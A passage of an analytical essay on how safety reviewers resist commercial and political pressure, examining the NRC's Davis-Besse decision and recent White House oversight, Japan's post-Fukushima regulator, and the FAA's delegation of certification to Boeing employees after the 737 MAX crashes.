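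NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for Long Mott, a planned four-reactor plant in Texas, says the committee reviewed the "unique, novel, and noteworthy topics" in the safety case. It makes sense for a few part-time experts to concentrate on what is new, but this depends on somebody recognising which topics are noteworthy, and nobody could have recognised the boron problem as noteworthy before somebody thought of it.

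Outsiders can also see disagreement in the commissioners' published votes. After Fukushima, the NRC made American plants reassess their flood and earthquake risks, and its staff proposed requiring plants to prepare for the larger hazards that some of those studies found. In January 2019 the commission voted three to two to remove that requirement. Anyone could still read what the staff had recommended and why two commissioners thought the majority was wrong.

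The commission can choose not to publish its votes. *Chairman Nieh's Comments on SECY-26-0062* (Nieh, 2026) records his vote on the future of stocks of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. The heading limiting the vote sheet to the NRC "unless the Commission determines otherwise" was crossed out for release. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency was not publishing all the votes for certain activities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). He said he trusted that the NRC was doing great work, but that "it's always good to be able to verify that".

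### Davis-Besse

The best-documented failure of these protections began in early 2001, when the owner of a reactor in South Carolina found cracks in nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. If a crack was bad enough, the pressure inside could eject a nozzle, and cooling water would pour out. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. On 3 August the NRC asked plants with similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

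By late autumn, only two of the plants at issue had not carried out the inspections, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). One was Davis-Besse in Ohio. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it already planned to shut down the reactor for refuelling.

According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the NRC's staff tested the request against five safety principles and concluded that the plant failed four of them. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, NRC's *Order Modifying License*, which includes the words "effective immediately". All the relevant offices, including the agency's lawyers, agreed to it, and on 21 November the director of reactor regulation sent it to the commissioners for information.

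Eight days later, the same director concluded that Davis-Besse could run safely until 16 February if FirstEnergy took some precautions, such as putting an extra operator in the control room. The NRC never issued the order.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February as agreed. On 7 March it found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid leaking from cracked nozzles had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years, and had reached a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an inquiry by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

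#### The dispute over money

The NRC has an inspector general, an internal investigator who does not answer to the staff under investigation. In December 2002 he reported that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

The NRC staff had lost the argument over the 31 December deadline because it had no scientific basis. The agency had picked the date to give plants a convenient five months, and the staff had no good answer when asked why that day was any safer than 1 January. They now had to justify stopping, when FirstEnergy should have had to justify continuing. The engineers at Morton Thiokol were in much the same position on the eve of the *Challenger* launch. The director told the inspector general that he lacked a legal basis for the order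 and so had never meant to issue it, although the agency's lawyers had approved it.

The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), their chairman's reply, makes several fair points. The NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, and had drafted the order in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The relevant experts had agreed unanimously, as the inspector general's report acknowledged, that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern. The nozzle cracks turned out to be of the sizes and types the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the hole in the lid, so the commissioners thought it unfair to judge the decision by it. They conceded only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions.

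David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream that top regulators had overridden the concerns of the NRC's engineers. His account is hard to reconcile with unanimous agreement, unless the engineers changed their minds or gave up. Some of them may have found FirstEnergy's further arguments convincing. If so, the record should show which argument resolved their concerns about each safety principle.

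The NRC gave no rationale for its decision for more than a year, and GAO could not tell whether or how the plant had come to satisfy the principles it had failed. Three engineering professors who advised GAO also found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate, which was too low but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. This is the strongest evidence that something other than the safety analysis affected the decision. It does not prove that money did, since the staff may simply have been reluctant to issue an order that FirstEnergy could contest.

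The delay added only 47 days to several years of corrosion. The NRC's larger failure was to miss the corrosion. Its resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but did not realise what it meant. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay.

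None of the NRC's protections stopped the decision. Separation from the Department of Energy did not help, because the pressure came from the company's costs and the agency's own wish not to be burdensome. The dissent procedures could not help once the experts had all agreed. A rule requiring the director to explain in writing why he was abandoning a completed order would have come closer to stopping the decision. GAO recommended something similar, guidance on how to decide whether to shut down a plant, but the NRC rejected the recommendation.

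### Japan before and after Fukushima

In 2001, Japan set up a new nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials could spend one posting promoting the industry and the next inspecting its reactors.

Retired officials also moved into the industry, a practice the Japanese call *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 the ministry counted 68 former officials who had taken senior or advisory posts at power companies over the previous 50 years. One had run the ministry's energy agency until the summer of 2010 and a few months later became an adviser to Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. He resigned soon after the disaster.

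In July 2012, an inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed "collusion" between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric. In one of its examples, regulators told companies that they need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and then asked the companies to write the justification. Such a loss of power led to the meltdowns. In most cases of pressure, an applicant persuades a reviewer to accept a weak argument, but here the regulators reached the conclusion before they had an argument for it.

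The inquiry had the advantage of hindsight, and the regulator's place inside the ministry cannot explain everything, since Tokyo Electric's own managers had also put off protecting the plant against a large tsunami. But the inquiry showed that over a long period regulators had repeatedly softened or postponed safety measures because the companies objected, which is the kind of pattern Carpenter and Moss demand as proof of capture.

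Japan abolished the agency in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. Its staff generally may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Every reactor had to pass a new review before restarting.

The authority approved 17 reactors before it refused one. In November 2024 it rejected Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, because a fault near the reactor might be active and might run beneath it. Japanese rules forbid placing the most important parts of a plant on a fault that might move. Japan Atomic Power, the owner, had applied in 2015 and insisted that the fault was not a danger. The authority rejected the reactor without proving that the fault was active, because it found that the company had failed to rule this out.

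Refusing was politically inconvenient because the government wanted more reactors running, but the company had made the decision easier by rewriting old records of rock samples, which twice halted the review. The refusal shows that a Japanese regulator can now hold an applicant to the burden of proof and survive, though it doesn't show whether the regulator's other 17 decisions, all approvals, were right.

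The authority is still vulnerable to time pressure. In February 2023 it voted four to one for new safety rules that fitted a government plan to let some reactors run for more than 60 years. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who led the Tsuruga review, voted against. A colleague who voted in favour complained that a deadline set outside the authority had rushed them.

### White House review of the NRC's rules

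In the United States, the separation that Japan copied has weakened since 2025. Under the president's February 2025 order on independent agencies, the NRC must send its significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which already reviewed other agencies' rules for the White House. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) explains that a draft becomes public only once the NRC and OIRA agree on it, and that the president decides if they can't agree. Outsiders therefore no longer see what the NRC wanted before the White House commented. According to one person familiar with the exchanges, OIRA's aim was "that there be no daylight between the White House and the NRC".

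Elected officials have a better claim to shape rules than to decide whether a particular product is safe, but the two overlap. The NRC approves casks that store used fuel by amending a rule, and the White House has also reviewed certificates for these casks. Its review therefore already covers some decisions about the safety of particular products.

The review has also slowed rules that the industry wanted. In May 2025 the NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule to regulate fusion machines separately from ordinary reactors. It went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced reactors, complained that the White House was adding hurdles while shortening the time for experts to comment.

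NRC staff also expected the review to delay or alter the agency's new licensing route for advanced reactors. The agency nevertheless finished work on it in March 2026. By May, according to the American Nuclear Society, the NRC had 33 rules in progress, compared with three to six in a typical year. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said White House review was one reason some of them might miss the president's deadline. He denied that the agency was rushing and said people had discussed the contents of the rules for a very long time.

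The Department of Energy has also gained influence at the NRC. One of its lawyers, Seth Cohen, sits on an NRC steering committee with the agency's top manager and its general counsel, who also came from the department. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. They spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge their motives. Two Energy Department officials said Adam Blake, whom the administration had placed at the NRC, had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

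Radiation limits are a more concrete example. In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped its rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", and the energy secretary wrote in a memo that this would advance the department's discussions with the NRC. In July the NRC proposed dropping its own version of the rule. When Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment, Nieh (2026) replied that 45 days was enough. The president had already ordered the NRC to reconsider the science behind the rule, and the NRC's experts may sincerely agree with the change. Still, Congress tried in 1974 to prevent the promoter of nuclear power from leading the regulator in this way.

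### The "rubber stamp" remark

The 2025 order also created a shortcut for reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already approved and tested. The NRC is not supposed to reopen safety questions that those departments have settled, unless something new comes up.

*DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, July 2025) reported that Blake had gone further at a meeting in May. It cited three people who knew about the meeting, two of whom said that Blake used the words "rubber stamp". But according to Camacho, who placed the meeting in early June, David Wright, then the chairman, attributed the remark to Cohen when he told senators about it that September. Another person familiar with the meeting said that Wright had misrepresented Cohen, and that Cohen was only proposing that NRC staff join the Energy Department's process so that the two agencies could review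 a design at the same time.

The accounts differ on who spoke, when, and what the speaker meant. Senators were questioning Wright's independence, so he had a reason to present himself as standing firm, and the anonymous defender had a reason to make the proposal sound harmless. Somebody probably used the phrase, since several people recalled it separately.

The policy that followed is closer to the milder version. Guidance from January 2026 lets NRC staff observe a developer's work with the other departments, ask questions and give feedback on safety. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from those departments' programmes, according to an agency announcement carried by Newsroom America. Reusing good test data saves work without weakening the review, as long as the NRC can still find the data inadequate. Stephen Burns, a former chairman, liked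 the January guidance but said it would matter more how the NRC handles designs that the other departments have approved. If the NRC refused one, or even demanded a new test, that would suggest it can still judge the data for itself.

### Who is left to review

The NRC is attempting all this with far fewer people. It had roughly 2,800 full-time staff at the beginning of 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. In May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The departures amount to nearly a fifth of the early-2025 workforce.

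The losses have slowed. Figures in NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) imply that 289 people left and 17 joined between October 2025 and March 2026. In the next three months, 68 left and 55 joined, although the new arrivals may include some of the roughly 50 student summer interns.

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) put the NRC's net staff loss between July 2024 and June 2026 at about 500 and found that voluntary retirements accounted for most of it. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023) had already reported that the agency struggled to hire and keep the staff it needed to license new kinds of reactor. A third of NRC employees were eligible to retire, double the government average, according to FEDweek's *NRC Policies Aid Retention, but Long Process Hampers Recruitment, Says Report*. Some of the voluntary retirements may still have been a response to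 events, as people who could have retired years earlier decided to leave in 2025.

Their departure matters for independence as well as expertise. Engineers who can already retire on a full pension have much less to fear from an angry manager than new recruits on probation do, so the NRC may have lost many of the people best placed to object.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses so that it could compete for staff. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had paid $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a reorganisation and a planning tool that would identify the most serious gaps. The agency has postponed the tool several times.

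### What an early permit can show

Despite the losses, the NRC has been deciding faster. In May 2025 it shortened its target schedules to match the 18-month limit in the president's order, and it plans to make the deadlines binding by rule. In October 2026 it also began capping the total it bills an applicant for the hours spent on a review.

The staff accepted an application to build a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in July 2025 and finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, after moving the schedule forward by five months. The Long Mott evaluation, due in November 2026, was ready in October. The agency also issued a construction permit for the Natrium plant, designed by the Bill Gates-backed company TerraPower, and renewed an older plant's licence in under 12 months.

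These decisions show that the NRC can meet the new timetable, which many of its critics doubted. They also weaken the claim that a reactor review has to take years. They provide much less evidence about whether the reviews were good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 reviews miss something important because of haste. If 80% of these hasty reviews and 40% of the thorough ones finish early, then 16 hasty reviews and 32 thorough ones finish early. A third of the early reviews are hasty, compared with a fifth of all reviews. An early finish is therefore a reason to look more closely, but two-thirds of the early reviews are still thorough.

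Factors other than pressure could explain the speed. The NRC had already examined the Clinch River site for an earlier permit. An NRC official also credits artificial intelligence with cutting months from reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Finishing ahead of schedule also depends partly on how generous the schedule was.

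A construction permit is also only the first of two decisions. For Long Mott, the staff reviewed a preliminary design and found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would meet the requirements. The owner still needs a licence to operate the plant, so reviewers will have another chance to catch a mistake. But by then the company will have spent heavily on construction, and reviewers will find it much harder to refuse.

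As with drug reviews, hours worked would be better evidence than dates. The NRC billed $213 million for its services in the 2025 fiscal year and $126 million in the first nine months of 2026, a pace about a fifth lower. That could mean staff are spending less time on each application, but the totals can't confirm it, because the agency also cut its hourly rate for advanced reactors and a government shutdown interrupted its billing.

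A refusal would be more revealing, as Japan's refusal of Tsuruga 2 was. The agency can still make findings that companies dislike. The NRC (2026) sent a formal letter to Holtec, a nuclear company, after inspectors found a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for a workplace where employees are reluctant to raise safety concerns. However, criticising how a company treats its staff is a smaller step than refusing to approve its reactor.

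The most direct evidence would come from the NRC's own employees. In the September 2026 letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the changes made under the president's order, along with management's replies. They also requested the safeguards committee's letters and the commissioners' vote sheets. They gave the agency 15 days to respond, and no reply seems to have become public by early December.

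The request covers rules, guidance and reorganisation, so it would not turn up an objection to an individual permit. If it turned up no objections, the staff might have agreed with the changes, or the people most likely to object might have left or been afraid to speak up.

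## Aviation: reviewers employed by the manufacturer

The NRC employs its own reviewers, but in American aviation, the company that builds a new airliner also employs most of the people who check it against the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises these employees to approve work on its behalf. For decades, these delegated reviewers have handled more than 90% of the certification work on large airliner projects, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

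There is a strong case for using reviewers employed by the manufacturer, though it looks like the opposite of insulating them from pressure. An engineer who has spent ten years on a wing knows which load test gave an odd reading, which a visiting official would learn only by asking the right question. The FAA also could not staff every check. Final assembly of Boeing's 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 manufacturing processes, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking over all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Many of those employees would have to come from the manufacturers.

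Manufacturers also have good reason to want honest reviews, because a crash can badly damage their business. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. But a manager who has to deliver an aircraft by Friday may give little thought to what a crash would cost the company five years later.

Congress has allowed delegation since the 1920s, and flying has become very safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a major American passenger airline or its regional partners killed more than one person. Pilot training, air traffic control and engines also improved, so it is unclear from the record how much delegation contributed. But delegation is compatible with very safe flying, and anyone who wants to abolish it has to account for that.

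### How a Boeing employee comes to act for the FAA

The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers, who answered to FAA staff for their delegated work. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company appoint and manage its own reviewers. Approval now works roughly as follows:

1. The FAA checks that Boeing has the facilities, experienced people and written procedures to review its own work, and grants the authorisation for a fixed number of years.
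2. Boeing picks an experienced engineer or inspector to join its unit of about 1,000 delegated reviewers. Since 2022 the FAA has also had to approve new members.
3. Boeing's designers prepare evidence that a part meets a particular rule, such as a test report on a door.
4. A delegated reviewer examines the evidence and, if satisfied, records on the FAA's behalf that the part complies.
5. An FAA team oversees the unit and can keep any decision for itself. The FAA issues the certificate for the whole design.
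6. When each aircraft is finished, a delegated reviewer or an FAA inspector examines it and issues an airworthiness certificate. Boeing cannot deliver the aircraft without one.

A reviewer doing delegated work is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing pays the reviewer's salary and decides how much other work the reviewer has to do. A panel of outside and government experts completed the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* in February 2024. The panel found that an engineer's company supervisor controlled the engineer's pay and career path and helped assess the engineer's delegated work each year.

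A delegated reviewer has only one employer, and in that respect is more dependent than the auditors in Gujarat, who could lose one client and still have others. An outside evaluator embedded in an AI company is less dependent on that company, as long as another organisation pays the evaluator's salary.

### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with engines that burned much less fuel. American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which was quicker than designing a new airliner.

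A major selling point of the new model, the 737 MAX, was that existing 737 pilots could fly it without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Anyone at Boeing who drew attention to a difference between the old and new models therefore risked costing the company a lot of money.

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane set off the software. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

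The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four delegated reviewers knew about the session, but none told the FAA. According to Stars and Stripes, the committee concluded that people who were supposed to keep the FAA informed had "left the FAA largely in the dark". In a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted while the company was developing the MAX, about a third of delegated reviewers were worried about interference and about what would happen if they reported it.

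The survey makes pressure a plausible reason for the four reviewers' silence, but they may instead have expected their colleagues to fix the problem or assumed that somebody else would tell the FAA. Deception also played a part. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airlines needed. Those pilots were not delegated reviewers. Protecting reviewers from pressure does not help if the company hides the evidence from them or from the regulator.

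The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's urging. On the MAX, the specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. On the 787, they were concerned about lightning protection. Neither problem contributed to the crashes, but both cases show that a manufacturer can get reviewers overruled even when the government employs them.

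This practice seems to have continued after the MAX investigations. FAA staff told the 2024 panel that Boeing and FAA managers had made agreements that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's delegated reviewers, without consulting either group. Managers are entitled to decide that a specialist is wrong, but if they do so without hearing the specialist's reasons, the evidence is unlikely to have persuaded them.

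After the crashes, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that radical changes could make flying less safe. The House investigators thought the system had failed. Both could be right, since delegation may work for thousands of routine findings and still fail on the few that threaten a company's biggest product.

### Nimrod's independent adviser

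Safety case review can fail under commercial pressure even when the reviewer works outside the manufacturer. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod safety case is a well-documented example. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the case for the defence ministry team that managed the aircraft. That team also hired the independent adviser, QinetiQ, a defence research company that had recently been part of the ministry.

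According to *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave's full 2009 report, QinetiQ never established what its role was. It did not check that BAE had rated the risks sensibly or backed up its claims that they were under control. At the decisive meeting at the end of August 2004, BAE presented the work as complete and asked the ministry to accept it. QinetiQ sent someone it had not properly briefed. It later endorsed the safety case anyway, with the fatal hazard unresolved.

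Haddon-Cave judged QinetiQ's approach lax and compliant. The ministry's team wanted the safety case finished, and QinetiQ wanted to keep the ministry as a customer. Nobody had to threaten QinetiQ, and asking no questions also saved it effort. Morton Thiokol was in a similar position before the *Challenger* launch, although its engineers did object.

The general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway may explain some of the carelessness, but it cannot explain why QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on work it had not read. Although QinetiQ was independent of BAE, it depended on the customer, which wanted the same answer as BAE.

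The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying separately from the teams that buy and manage aircraft. This meant that the people who needed a safety case to be accepted no longer chose who would check it.

### The reforms of 1996 and 2020

Congress had tried to separate the promotion of aviation from safety regulation long before the MAX. The 1958 law that created the FAA required it to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, critics blamed this double duty for lax supervision of the airline. Later that year, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority.

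The change was much weaker than the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission, which moved the promoters to another agency. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to alter the FAA's organisation or functions, and mainly wanted to correct a public perception of conflict. The FAA certified the MAX twenty-one years later. There is little reason to think the reform changed how anyone reviewed aircraft.

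The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 banned a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with delegated reviewers, which the FAA calls undue pressure. It also required the FAA to approve new reviewers and to provide advisers within the agency whom reviewers could contact. According to Aviation Week, every delegated reviewer at Boeing now has at least one named contact at the FAA.

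In September 2022 the FAA told manufacturers to report every allegation of undue pressure to the agency. It also proposed annual surveys to find incidents that nobody had formally reported. Boeing had already moved the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom reviewers could approach in confidence.

### Fines, interviews and a backlog

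In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million over the 787 factory in South Carolina (FAA, 2020). It alleged that managers had put undue pressure on delegated reviewers there, and that for 20 months two groups of these reviewers had reported to managers outside the approved structure. The FAA found that the reviewers had still made sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them. Pressure does not always work, but reviewers who resist it are also more likely to report it, so the known cases may overstate how often reviewers resist.

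In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 delegated reviewers. One said that reviewers were "supposed to be a rubber stamp". Another felt undue pressure but added, "I stand up to it." According to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*, the pressure was not necessarily overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule.

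Of the 32 people interviewed, 11 (about 35%) reported problems such as pressure or difficulty in being open with the FAA. Even if the FAA had picked the 32 at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 52%. The interviews are useful for learning what the pressure felt like, but they are weak evidence of how common it was.

The panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 had much more material, including over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It thought that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation. The company could still punish reviewers through their pay, or through the ranking it used to choose whom to lay off temporarily. Some reviewers said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently or made changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested.

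The panel also found that the ban on interference had made some reviewers and designers reluctant to discuss whether a design complied. Some people perceived a heated technical argument as interference. A rule against pressure can discourage legitimate argument if people cannot tell persuasion from interference.

In October 2024 the inspector general reported that the FAA was slow to resolve allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories. The FAA had closed only 14 of 34, after an average of 335 days each, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing often left out details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's own investigation, and the FAA had added another layer of internal review. A reviewer who complained might therefore work beside the accused manager for more than a year before the FAA reached a conclusion.

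The most recent fine concerns the kind of pressure that the 2020 law banned. A Boeing employee pressed a delegated reviewer to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the reviewer had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA (2025) proposed fines totalling $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the payment was not public until Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported it in September.

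Senator Richard Blumenthal called the fine inadequate because Boeing could treat it as a cost of doing business. The fine equaled about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so only Congress can make such fines larger. There is no sign that earlier fines deterred anyone. Boeing paid $1.2 million in 2021 over the South Carolina allegations, and the pressure recurred within three years.

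### More pressure or better reporting?

Boeing employees' reports to Speak Up, the company's confidential channel, rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). The reports cover all kinds of safety and quality concerns, including undue pressure. Boeing interprets the increase as a sign of growing trust, but it could also be evidence that the factories were getting worse.

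The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. For example, if a factory has 100 incidents in a year and employees report one in ten, there are 10 reports. If there are 80 incidents the next year but employees report four in ten, there are 32 reports. Reports have then risen by 220% although incidents have fallen by a fifth. If employees had kept reporting one in ten, 32 reports would have meant 320 incidents.

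In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, received over six times as many reports in January and February 2024 as in the same months of 2023. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) attributes the increase to the company's efforts to encourage reporting. But an accident like that also makes people look harder for faults, even without encouragement, so the timing fits both explanations.

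Anonymous surveys can help, because they ask everyone and do not depend on who is brave enough to file a complaint. Boeing's surveys of its delegated reviewers show a steep fall in perceived interference:

| Year | Who ran the survey | Reviewers who perceived interference |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Boeing | 40.1% |
| 2022 | Outside company | 13.9% |
| 2023 | Outside company | 12.1% |
| 2024 | Outside company | 8.9% |

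Most of the fall came between 2019 and 2022, when the surveyor and the questions both changed, so the figures for those two years are not really comparable. The decline from 2022 to 2024 is more convincing and probably too large to be chance. Boeing has announced a significant improvement between 2022 and 2025 but gave no percentage, so the 2025 figure could still be worse than the 2024 one.

The 2024 survey may also understate interference, because a third of the reviewers did not answer and people who fear retaliation may be the least willing to respond. If 20% of the non-respondents had experienced interference, the overall figure would have been nearly 13% instead of 8.9%. Some of the improvement may also have come from a change in the reviewers' work. FAA managers told the inspector general that delegated reviewers were most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection before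 delivery. By the time of the 2022 survey, the FAA had taken that task away from them for both the 737 MAX and the 787. Any improvement that came from this change could disappear now that they have the task back.

Even so, better reporting explains the combination of rising reports and falling survey figures more easily than a surge in pressure on reviewers does. These trends do not show that the pressure has gone. In 2024, more than 50 survey respondents said they had experienced interference within the past year, while the inspector general counted 34 formal allegations over more than two years. His count excluded reviewers who work on design, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same group, but the gap suggests that many incidents never become formal cases.

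Factory workers were less positive than the delegated reviewers. In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the result in *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). These workers build the aircraft that the reviewers must pass or reject, so when they rush, reviewers have more faults to find and disappoint more people by reporting them.

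Boeing could help explain a rise in interference reports by asking reviewers who experienced interference whether they reported it, and by publishing the share of complaints that investigators upheld. That share should fall as reports increase if people are simply reporting more minor incidents, but stay the same or rise if pressure is getting worse.

### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The clearest measured improvement is in how quickly the FAA learns of a complaint. Boeing used to take almost six months on average to notify the agency of an allegation. After June 2023, when Boeing published new procedures to meet the FAA's requirement, it notified the agency within seven days. Faster notification has not yet led to quicker decisions.

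There is less evidence that Boeing's reorganisation has worked. The 2024 panel asked Boeing for figures on this, but Boeing provided none. Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing has since said publicly that 2024 was the first full year under the new structure, so the latest survey results may partly reflect it. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding company supervisors from the annual assessment of delegated work. That would make reviewers' careers depend less on their verdicts, but Boeing would still pay them.

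The FAA's inspections offer the best evidence about what happens when the manufacturer no longer makes the final decision. The agency took over issuing the final certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. Before that, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time and expect a reviewer to fit the inspection around the delivery schedule. The FAA made Boeing book inspections in advance, which removed one source of pressure on inspectors, regardless of their character.

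In August 2023 FAA officials asked to return the work to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved, but the inspector general analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA could not produce any criteria for returning the work, and the managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the Alaska Airlines panel blew out.

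That accident also shows the limits of an independent final inspection. Boeing had delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when only the FAA could issue certificates for the MAX. Factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without putting back the bolts that held it in place. The cabin lining then covered the gap, so even an inspector independent of Boeing could not see that the bolts were missing. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the accident investigators blamed both Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight and the FAA's ineffective inspections and audits.

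The FAA was more careful when it next considered returning the work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years, the same as in 2022 and two years less than the usual term. From 29 September the FAA (2025) let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing's reviewers and the agency's inspectors working alternate weeks. If pressure had been causing Boeing's reviewers to overlook faults, they would probably have recorded fewer problems than the inspectors. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups' findings were comparable, and it allowed Boeing to certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

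This was a sensible test, and much better than one official's judgement in 2023. But everyone knew who was responsible for reviews each week, and Boeing had a strong reason not to pressure its reviewers while it was trying to regain the work. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how small a difference the comparison could have detected. Unannounced reinspections of aircraft that Boeing's reviewers have passed, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, would show whether the results last now that the trial is over.

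After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit had reached 47 by the summer of 2026, an increase of nearly a quarter. Unless Boeing has added reviewers at the same rate, each has less time per aircraft, and having less time made American patent examiners more lenient.

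The FAA has kept more of the critical work on new designs for itself. In August 2026, it approved a smaller version of the MAX, the MAX-7, after almost a decade of review. According to the FAA (2026), its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and the way pilots interact with the aircraft. The original MAX review failed in those areas. The FAA can examine a few critical systems this closely and leave thousands of routine findings to delegated reviewers. But this does not protect its specialists from their own managers, which was the problem in the rudder cable dispute.

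In November 2026 the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

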